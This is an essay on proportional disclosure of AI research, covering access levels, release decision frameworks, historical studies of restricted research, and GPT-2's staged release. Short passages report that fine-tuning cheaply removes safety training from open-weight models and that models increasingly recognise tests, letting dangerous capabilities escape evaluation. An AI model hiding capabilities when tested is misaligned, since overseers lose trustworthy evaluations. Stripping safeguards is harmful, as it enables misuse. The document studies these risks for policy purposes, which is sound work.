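# Proportional disclosure of AI research: the policies that could make it standard practice, and the benefits of open publication at stake

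## What proportional disclosure is and how a release decision is made

Proportional disclosure, which some writers call proportional release, means releasing an AI finding, model, dataset or tool as openly as its risk allows. Researchers who follow it publish harmless results in full, share riskier ones with fewer people or in a reduced form, and hold dangerous ones back until defences exist. It matters most for dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both good and harm. For example, a program that finds security flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to the engineers who fix those flaws.

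AI researchers have customarily published openly, but the case for exceptions is several years old. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) noted a conflict within the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, which calls for restricting access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, but also holds that AI research should remain open to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most disagreements over publication come from differing beliefs more than from differing values. People disagree about how the danger of misuse compares with the danger of leaving AI in the hands of a few wealthy groups, and about whether holding work back achieves anything if another team will soon publish the same thing. They also disagree about how soon much more harmful systems will arrive, which affects whether it is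 worth building review procedures early.

### The parts of a research output

An AI project usually produces several things that can go out separately:

- the fact that a result exists
- the paper that reports the evidence
- the method, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it
- the code
- the data
- the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine how it behaves
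- hosted access, which lets people use a model on its developer's servers without receiving the model itself

Each part gives an outsider something different. Others learn from an announcement that a result is possible, and may try to achieve it themselves. A paper lets them judge the claim. A competent team can rebuild the work from the method and code, and with the data it can also retrain the model or look for errors in what the model learned. Weights let outsiders run the finished model without training it. Hosted access provides only the model's answers, on terms the developer sets.

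The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts access to models into seven levels. Its example of the most closed level is Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use. Next come models that people can reach only through an application, such as the image generator Midjourney, then models that other programs can call, then models that customers can fine-tune, or train further for their own purposes. The fifth level is open weights, which anyone may download, run and alter, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two levels add data and code, one with licence restrictions and the other without. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a model family that is nearly as open as possible. Its developers released the weights and training code under a permissive licence and used only public datasets, each of which they identify by version.

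The word "open" therefore conveys little on its own. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) defines a fully open source system as one that comes with everything needed to reproduce it, including the training data. The Open Source Initiative's standard accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the data instead, and people in the field still dispute whether that is enough.

Whittlestone and Ovadya separate what is released from when it is released and to whom. Staged release varies the timing, with the researcher publishing a work in steps and checking between them. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing the paper and the general architecture first, then hosted access, and finally the weights. Tiered access varies the distribution, giving users different amounts of a work depending on who they are and why they need it.

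Releasing a part does not guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore distinguishes availability from accessibility. A very large model with public weights is available to every university but accessible only to those with the hardware to run it. The need for hardware also slows some attackers, though not rich ones.

Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few laboratories always publish working systems or enough detail for easy replication, and that the reasons are often practical or commercial. When a laboratory withholds part of a project for safety, it has usually already left other parts unpublished for those reasons.

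### Why nobody can recall open weights

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has copied it can run the model without the developer's servers, permission or knowledge. Websites that host models can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the developer of a hosted model can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of use, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. The developer of a hosted model can also fix a fault once for everybody, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who choose to install it.

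Safeguards inside the model do not fill the gap, because further training can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Lermen and colleagues (2023, cited in Toh and Jain) removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Few users could do this themselves, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for ordinary users to download. They conclude that a developer should test an open model in the most dangerous form that a well-equipped outsider could give it. The strongest defence they identify is leaving hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Even then, a user can supply the missing material along with the question.

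These difficulties also apply to strong models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

Papers, code and data also cannot be recalled once published, but weights leave the recipient less to do. Someone who reads about a method still needs skill, computing power and time to turn it into a working capability, and a misuser may fail for lack of any of these.

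Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close a model once it is open, which favours waiting when the risk is uncertain. But a developer could make the same argument every year and never open the model, so the argument supports a delay only if somebody has said what would end the delay.

### The reasoning behind proportional disclosure

Malik and ul Haq (2025), in *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of Generative AI*, set out the argument more plainly than most. They start from a presumption in favour of disclosure, because researchers have a duty of openness and the public has a claim to the benefits of knowledge. A stronger duty, such as protecting lives, can override that presumption for a time. To judge when it does, they propose estimating the harm:

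Expected harm = probability of misuse × severity of consequences × population exposed

Suppose a tool has one chance in a thousand of being misused, and misuse would cost each of a million people $100. The expected harm is $100,000. If criminals are certain to misuse a second tool, at a cost of $1 to each of a thousand people, the expected harm is $1,000. The first tool therefore deserves far more caution, even though its misuse is unlikely.

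Withholding a model entirely can raise the expected harm, because it may prevent research that would have protected people from the model. Researchers can also release only part of their work. The proportional choice is the most open option that keeps the expected harm tolerable. Defences improve with time, so researchers must revisit the decision, and they should explain publicly why they are withholding anything.

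A release decision should depend on the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds, but the formula omits it. The formula measures all the harm that might follow a release, including harm that people could already do with other tools.

Malik and ul Haq's paper is more useful as a statement of the idea than as evidence for it. It appeared in a minor engineering journal, which accepted it twelve days after receiving it, and its references are unreliable. It cites "Emergent risks in large language models", by Carlini and colleagues, for the claim that language models can produce step-by-step code for attacking computers. The preprint number in that reference belongs to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), which is on another subject. A reference supporting open models also has the number of a different paper. The paper's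 reasoning does not depend on these citations, but its factual claims need checking.

### The Disclosure Decision Matrix

Malik and ul Haq turn the argument into a procedure with a Disclosure Decision Matrix. The user rates a work on four criteria and reads off one of three outcomes. The column headings, "low", "medium" and "high", are confusing because two of the rows run in reverse order. In those rows, the "low" column holds works for which defences are ready and works whose openness has high public benefit. The version below names each column by its outcome.

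| Criterion | Points to full release | Points to staged release or controlled access | Points to delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of misuse | Minor harm or inconvenience | Targeted harm, such as financial fraud | Widespread or catastrophic harm |
| Exploitability | Needs an expert or large resources | Needs moderate expertise or access | Anyone could do it |
| Available mitigation | Defences exist and are ready to use | Defences are in development | No known defences |
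| Public benefit of openness | High, for example for security research | Moderate, not urgent | Low |

In a hypothetical paper, a university team describes a program that can imitate any voice after hearing five seconds of it. Criminals could use it to phone people in a relative's voice and ask for money, which is targeted harm. Reproducing the work from the paper takes moderate expertise. Tools that detect imitation voices exist in laboratories but not yet in telephone networks. People who have lost their speech would benefit, though not within weeks. All four ratings fall in the middle column, so the outcome is staged release or controlled access.

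That still leaves the team to decide what to stage. Rating each part separately is more informative than giving the whole project a single rating, which would hide differences between the parts. The team can immediately announce the bare finding that five seconds of sound are enough, because it gives a criminal little help and banks that identify customers by voice urgently need to know. The weights would let anyone imitate a voice without expertise, which moves exploitability to the right-hand column.

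A work with mixed ratings is a harder test of the matrix. Malik and ul Haq's own example is GPT-2, the language model whose full version OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. They rate its severity and public benefit as medium, which points to staged release, but they also rate its exploitability as high and find that few defences existed, which points to restriction. They say that the combination of ratings determines the action, but the matrix has no rule for combining them. They head their verdict "Staged Release", then write a few lines later that OpenAI's conduct matched the recommendation of "a temporary restriction until mitigations improve", which is a different outcome in their table. Since OpenAI did some of each, the case would have seemed to confirm the matrix whichever of the two it recommended.

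Their two other cases, language models that write working attack code and Meta's 2023 release of the Llama 2 weights, are also mixed. The next table shows how two possible rules would decide all three cases, with outcomes numbered from 1 (full release) to 3 (restriction).

| Case | Severity | Exploitability | Mitigation | Public benefit | Malik and ul Haq's verdict | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
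| GPT-2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Staged release | 2.5 | 3 |
| Models that write attack code | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Controlled access | 2.5 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Staged or gated release | 2.0 to 2.25 | 3 |

Averaging the ratings puts the first two cases exactly on the line between outcomes. Using the highest rating would restrict all three, contradicting the published verdict in each case. Two committees could therefore agree on every rating and still reach opposite decisions if they combined the ratings differently.

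Toh and Jain do have a rule, the strict one. They sort AI systems into three tiers of access by capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field of use, and a combined measure of purpose and demonstrated safety, and assign each system to the highest tier that any of the four indicates. This rule is clear and hard to game, but it does not transfer well to the matrix. A program that anybody could use to send mildly annoying messages would be restricted because it would score 3 for exploitability. A harmless paper that interested nobody would also be restricted, because of its low public benefit. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so a very low severity should lower it however easy the misuse is. A better rule would probably judge severity first, count exploitability and missing defences only when the harm is serious, and weigh the public benefit separately at the end. Nobody has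 tested such a rule on real decisions.

Tse and colleagues, who work at the Beijing-founded safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, use a different method to reach much the same three outcomes. Their framework sorts models into a green zone for full release of weights, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspension. They also give no formula, and ask instead for an overall judgment of whether the setting of use, the likely misusers and the model's capability together exceed what society can absorb. As an example of the yellow zone, they describe how Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for evaluation in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened a programming interface, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account,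 but it shows that a staged release can end in open weights.

### Levels of disclosure, and who chooses between them

"Staged or controlled" covers a good deal of ground. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, divides disclosure more finely, into a ladder of four levels:

| Level | What the researcher releases |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
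| L1, public with redactions | The same material without the dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason |
| L2, controlled access | The sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who replicate or attack the work under agreed terms |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay now; the material itself once risks fall or defences exist |

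Proportional disclosure assumes that evidence for a claim can be separated from the means of reproducing a capability. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and adverse events but keep their manufacturing routes secret. Similarly, an AI laboratory could let outsiders check that a model is dangerous without releasing the model to everyone.

L1 changes the content of a release, L2 its distribution and L3 its timing, so a team can combine them rather than choose one. For example, it could publish a redacted paper today, give the weights to three replicators, and set a date for releasing the rest. The voice-imitation team would do well to take this approach.

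More original is Navaie's procedure for deciding. A committee of at least three people considers each restriction: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the field. For work that will justify deploying a model, a standing board takes over, on the pattern of the boards that review research on human subjects. The committee must write down:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
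2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
4. which level of the ladder applies
5. the date or condition for looking at the decision again

If any of the five is missing, that is reason enough to refuse the restriction. The members sign a public log entry listing the kinds of material they withheld. Anyone may appeal, and at least half of the committee that hears the appeal must be new to the case. The burden of proof thus falls on those who want to withhold material, which the matrix does not ensure.

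One weakness of the scheme is that Navaie wants the ladder to cover trade secrets as well as dangerous information. A company can honestly complete the five-part form only when it withholds something because it could do harm, since a trade secret has no misuser to describe. If the public log gives the same label to information withheld for safety and information withheld to protect a business, outsiders cannot tell which is which. Whittlestone and Ovadya had the same worry in 2019. They wanted established institutions to oversee such decisions so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

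There is little evidence yet on how this would work. Navaie checked a related scoring scheme on eight published papers, but has not tried the committee on a real decision. In a separate pilot, which Navaie coded alone, one of ten papers on AI alignment (the effort to keep AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values) met a basic marker for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the field already withholds a lot, mostly without a procedure.

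### When is a restriction itself proportionate?

European Union law has a proportionality test that starts from the restriction, rather than from the danger of the work as a matrix or a ladder does. To pass, a public measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, explains these three terms and applies them to the safety tests that regulators may require of AI developers.

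A measure is suitable if it consistently serves a legitimate aim with at least minimal effect. It is necessary if no measure that restricts less would achieve as much. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues compare three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The cheapest points the model towards the flawed code. If a model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. The other two tests are more realistic and cost more. A regulator might therefore begin with the cheapest test and require the expensive ones only if the first result is concerning.

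The same three steps can work for publishing. Suppose an authority wants to forbid the university team from releasing the weights of its voice-imitation program.

To pass the *suitability* test, the ban has to reduce fraud. It fails if an equally good program is already free to download, because the ban then changes almost nothing. It also fails if the authority stops this team but lets others publish the same thing.

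To test *necessity*, the authority must look for a less restrictive measure with the same effect. Hosted access for identified users, or a six-month delay while telephone companies install detectors, might prevent as much fraud as a permanent ban. If either would, the ban is unnecessary.

*Balance.* This step compares the frauds that the ban would prevent with the harm to patients, who would have to wait for a voice, and to researchers, who need the model weights to build better detectors. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the size and capacity of whoever carries the burden, which matters for a small university group.

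A regulator testing a model can start with the lightest test and move to heavier ones as evidence comes in, but nobody can tighten the conditions on weights that have already been released openly. The developer therefore has to start with limited access to the weights and loosen it later, and the authority or company must justify the remaining limits again at each review. Code or a paper with modest risks doesn't need this caution.

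The test leaves room for judgment. Courts allow regulators some discretion in complex technical cases, and Mougan and colleagues admit that there is not yet a scientific way to measure the benefit and the burden of an evaluation on a common scale. The principle also does not bind companies or journals that decide to withhold their own work. It is still useful to them because applying it requires them to name the harm that a restriction would prevent and the lighter measure that they rejected.

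### The policy levers

A researcher can follow any of these procedures voluntarily. Making them routine takes a policy lever, an instrument that changes what researchers release. There are five main kinds:

- A professional norm is an expectation that colleagues, conferences and journals uphold, for instance by asking authors to submit a statement of risks with a new model.
- A technical standard is a written procedure that many organisations adopt; Malik and ul Haq take as their model ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for disclosing flaws in software.
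- A funding condition ties a grant to a commitment, such as sharing data or submitting risky work to review.
- A company policy is a developer's own rule about what it releases, after which checks and with whose approval.
- A law imposes a duty that the state can enforce, such as the risk assessment that Malik and ul Haq would require before anyone openly releases a model above a set level of computing power or capability.

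## What open publication is worth: measured cases

Judging whether a restriction is balanced requires an estimate of the harm it does. Most of that harm is research that never happens, which nobody can observe directly. Economists have estimated it from natural experiments, in which a law or a contract closed off some pieces of research and left similar pieces open. The open pieces show roughly how much later research the closed ones would have led to without the restriction. The studies below, on genes, laboratory mice and wartime patents, all find that restrictions reduced later research. None concerns AI, and each applies to AI only in part.

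### Human genes behind a contract

In the late 1990s, two groups were racing to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project had begun in 1990, and from 1996 it required its laboratories to post new sequence online within 24 hours. The company Celera started in 1999 and published a draft in 2001 that included 1,682 genes the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could view Celera's data, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research. But Celera forbade redistribution, sold database access to drug companies for $5 million to $15 million a year, and required a negotiated licence for any commercial use. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project resequenced it, which it had done for all of them by 2003, as everyone involved had expected.

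*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared Celera's genes with the other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, a Celera gene had an average of 1.2 papers linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. If Celera's genes had been studied and used in tests at the same rate as the others, scientists would have published about 1,400 more papers and laboratories would have offered about 40 more tests.

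That gap overstates the effect of the restriction. The public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance, so Celera's genes were less promising from the start. When Williams controlled for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the shortfall fell to between 20% and 30%.

Williams also followed individual genes over time. Papers on a gene increased in the first year after it became public and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had only been holding back finished work until the restriction ended, there would have been a brief surge. Finally, Williams compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project re-sequenced in 2002 with the 635 that it re-sequenced in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the extra year under restriction was close to random. New papers soon appeared at similar rates for both groups,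 but knowledge of the genes released later stayed behind. The results are consistent with an extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year of research.

A closed AI model with hosted access is a similar arrangement, since many people can use it but few can build on it freely. AI researchers probably lose less, because a slightly weaker open model is good enough for many AI experiments, whereas a scientist studying one gene cannot use another. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. A delay of that length can still hold back research, since work on Celera's genes fell behind even though a free substitute was due within two years. Williams's figure is probably too high for one closed model among many, but it may be about right for a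 dataset or a capability that only one laboratory has.

Williams did not conclude that Celera did harm overall. Many observers credit the company's arrival with speeding up the public project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Commercial withholding can also fund work that would not otherwise exist, a benefit the study holds constant rather than measures.

### Laboratory mice under a simpler licence

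Access to a research tool can also become easier after it is already in use, which allows a comparison before and after. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering mice. Academics who wanted these mice had to obtain costly licences and report to DuPont every year, as the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) recounts. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements did not affect mice made with the rival knock-out technique, which academics could already use freely.

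*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations approximate use. The study compared how citations to papers on the DuPont-controlled mice changed after the agreements with how citations to papers on unaffected mice changed over the same period.

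| Citations counted | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| In the first three years, after an allowance for publishing delays | +22% |
| In later years | +43% |
| To Cre-lox mice | +47% |
| To Onco mice | +27% |
| By senior authors who had never cited that mouse | +38% |
| By senior authors who had cited it before | +13%, not statistically significant |

Most of the growth came from newcomers. The number of subject keywords not previously attached to a given mouse also rose, by 26%, which suggests that researchers were using the mice in new kinds of research. Established users had already paid for access and could continue along familiar lines, but a laboratory with an untested idea had less reason to buy a licence for an experiment that might lead nowhere.

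In the journal version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This runs against a common defence of restrictions, that people invent less when they cannot control their inventions. The sample of affected mice was small, with 28 Cre-lox papers and 102 Onco papers, so the separate figures for each technique are less reliable than the overall result.

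Like model weights, engineered mice are tools that other scientists adapt for their own experiments. But opening weights may bring in fewer newcomers than opening access to mice did, because many newcomers to AI lack the computers to run a large model, while most newcomers to mouse research already had a laboratory.

DuPont's restrictions were also commercial, so the study measures a benefit of openness in a case where relaxing them put nobody in danger.

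### Patents that the US government kept secret

The closest historical parallel to withholding AI research because of its hazards is the US system of patent secrecy orders during the Second World War. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. It issued more than 11,000 orders, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic materials and other fields. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison.

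The orders were easier to impose than to lift. A recommendation from one reviewing agency could trigger an order, but the office would cancel it only if all four agreed. An official wrote in 1945 of a "natural tendency" to play safe and leave orders in force. The office cancelled nearly all of them together on 30 November 1945.

An invention filed in 1940 could remain secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with open patents from the same technical class and filing year, and tested whether the difference depended on the length of secrecy. Among applicants who were not government research contractors, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Gross found no such pattern in patents that officials had considered for secrecy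 but left open, which suggests that secrecy itself reduced later work. He detected no effect among contractors or in the sample as a whole.

Gross found that the loss was mostly temporary. Inventors filing three or four years later were less likely to build on patents that had stayed secret for longer, but the difference then faded. Williams found a longer-lasting loss in research on genes, so it is unclear whether research catches up after a delay.

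Firms that received secrecy orders on a large share of their applications in a field were also less likely to patent there again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, although Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research. A university group whose AI papers repeatedly stall in a safety review might similarly change subject, and a count of withheld papers would not include the research it no longer does.

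The policy kept technology hidden. Gross traced words that first entered patent titles during the war. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than other new words in the text of open patents or in a large collection of scanned books, but their use jumped that year. AI developers would find such secrecy harder to maintain. Researchers move between companies, several laboratories often pursue the same idea, and no company can threaten a former employee with wartime penalties. The benefits of withholding AI research may therefore not last as long as Gross's results suggest, while the harm to research begins immediately.

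All three studies count papers, citations or products. They show that restrictions reduce later work, but they cannot show what that work was worth or how much harm a restriction prevented.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

There is no evidence of this kind for AI yet, but one recent release shows how publication helps people correct results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

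A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics manuscripts. The error broke an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The company also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

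The public notice was useful regardless of who found the sign error, because anyone who had begun to build on the three papers could learn which argument had failed and stop. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the collection, but that is not its error rate, because it includes only problems found in the first few days. OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

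OpenAI released the manuscripts but not the model that wrote them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). Withholding the model hardly affects readers' ability to check the mathematics, because a complete proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion.

OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to Chen, but outsiders cannot verify this without the model or its records. Willison (2026) noticed a similar gap in an earlier OpenAI release of ten proofs. The company said that each proof had cost less than $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success, so even correct proofs do not show how often the model fails.

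Most AI research is much harder to check from the paper alone than a proof is. If a team reports that a new training method makes models safer, much of the evidence is in its code, data and test results.

Some mathematicians also criticized the October release. An independent group that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI objected that nobody had asked for the work. It called the publication of more than 700 documents at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI. 金融界 reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, reposted the statement. The size of the release is a problem because experts need time to check results, and a company with a capable model can publish faster than they can read. Formal proofs reduce this burden, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem.

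### Open weights and independent safety research

One of the main arguments for releasing a model's weights is that outside researchers may need them to find out whether the model is safe. It is hard to establish how much safety research depends on open weights. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, write that open-weight models enable breakthrough research, but concede that comprehensive evidence of what these models contribute to the economy and society remains limited.

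The figures offered in place of direct evidence come from neighbouring fields. A European Commission study valued open science at €65 billion to €95 billion a year for the EU. Another study estimated that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. The software platform GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, up 98% in a year. The first two figures are not about AI models. The third shows that people are building things with AI, but not how many of them study safety or need model weights for that work.

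Whether a researcher needs a model's weights depends on the experiment. Hosted access is enough to test whether a model will answer dangerous questions. To test whether its safeguards survive further training, a researcher needs either the weights or a developer's service that allows such training. Studying the model's internal calculations normally requires the weights or a developer willing to run the analysis.

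In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues used Llama 2's open weights to remove its safety training. Özcan and colleagues describe another open-weight study, which found that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Both findings help developers improve safeguards, but they are also among the best evidence that open weights are risky, since the access that researchers used to study the danger also makes it possible.

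Looking inside models may become more important as tests of their behaviour become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A researcher who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether it behaves well in general or only when it detects a test. A researcher with access to the weights can also look for internal signs of the difference, although the search may fail.

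Published weights also make studies easier to repeat, because a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as someone keeps it. If a developer changes or withdraws a hosted model, later researchers cannot rerun an experiment on the same system.

None of this is an estimate like those for genes and mice, and no comparable study of open weights seems to exist. Researchers could do one by counting the safety papers on a model before and after its developer, having previously only hosted it, releases the weights, and comparing the change with that for similar models that stayed closed. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose staged release ended in open weights, would be a suitable case. The count should separate papers that needed the weights from those that used the model only for convenience, because otherwise it would exaggerate how much research a closed release prevents.

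### How much of the benefit survives tiered access

If selected people can do most of the valuable work, a developer may be able to avoid the risks of full release with little loss to science. There is good evidence that they can do the checking. In May 2026, before its larger releases, OpenAI sent a new proof privately to independent mathematicians. Nine of them, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, signed a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. One of the nine, Will Sawin, later extended the work by finding the value of a constant in the result.

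The wartime patents offer some support too. Contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention to reliable people, especially military suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of later citations to contractors' patents. The permission may not fully explain this, because contractors also had the government as a customer and took part in a large shared research effort.

Even the mouse study is partly evidence for tiered access. The agreements gave academics a simple licence to use the mice but did not put them into the public domain. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository, supplied the animals. The 30% rise in citations therefore measures the benefit of easy access with conditions, which is encouraging for policies between secrecy and full release.

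Celera let academics use its data without charge for non-commercial research, yet research on its genes still fell behind. This may be partly because universities and non-profit organisations that bought database access paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Academics also could not redistribute the data, and they had to negotiate with Celera if their work led to a product, whereas the mouse agreements removed DuPont's claims on later discoveries. Williams's figures combine academic and commercial work, so they do not show how much of the loss occurred among those entitled to free use.

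The terms of access therefore matter at least as much as whether access exists. A standard form that any qualified researcher can complete preserves much more of the benefit of open publication than a negotiation over each project. Inviting selected researchers is a poor substitute for either. OpenAI could identify nine distinguished mathematicians able to check a proof, but much of the value of DuPont's mice came from new uses found by laboratories that nobody would have thought to invite.

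Private sharing also makes it harder to settle who deserves credit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI said it had started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two other famous problems had been solved. Dated public records would let outsiders compare the claims without relying on private messages and recollections, though they would not resolve every dispute. Without such records, researchers who fear losing credit may avoid sharing unfinished work or using a company's models to complete it.

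Open weights alone do not provide accountability. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders could examine the models but could not see how the company had decided they were safe to release. A developer that withholds its weights could still publish such an assessment.

Defence is different because the people who most need the information are often easy to identify. In the voice-imitation example, banks need the public warning, and the engineers who repair their systems need the details of the flaw. Sending the details only to those engineers may preserve most of the benefit, if the developer knows who they are.

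The table sets out the five benefits, the part of a release that delivers each, and how much tiered access is likely to preserve.

| Benefit | Part of the release that delivers it | What tiered access can preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Checking of results | Code, data and proofs | Most of it, if the checkers are independent and free to publish their findings |
| Follow-on work | Methods | Much of it, if any qualified researcher can join on simple terms; far less if access is by invitation |
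| Defence | Warnings and details of flaws | Probably most of it, if everyone gets the warning and those who can repair the flaw get the details |
| Wide access | Weights | Use of the model through hosted access, but not the freedom to alter it or keep a copy |
| Credit and public accountability | A public record | Little, unless the record itself is public; it can leave out the dangerous details |

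## GPT-2 and conference ethics rules: professional norms from 2019 to 2026

A professional norm is the easiest policy to try because it needs neither money nor legal authority, but it works only if enough colleagues follow it. AI researchers have tried two versions since 2019. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 and hoped other laboratories would do the same, and conferences began asking authors to discuss the harm their work could do.

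### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. It usually needed a few attempts to produce a good passage, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. At its best, it stayed coherent for a page or more.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) explained that people could use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text, and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, and said it was unsure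 that the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the restriction to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

The February announcement promised more public discussion in six months but gave no schedule for releasing the rest. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" only in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The full sequence of releases took nine months.

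| 2019 | Largest model made public | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and text-generating code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a template agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

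Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter one, so the marginal risk of releasing it was low.

Because OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies of GPT-2, it looked for public signs of misuse, asked experts what misuse it might be missing, and gave the larger models to outside researchers. It named four partners in August. Cornell University studied whether GPT-2's text persuaded readers, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had further training.

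In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected which GPT-2 articles to show. Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91, and the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason for releasing the largest model in November.

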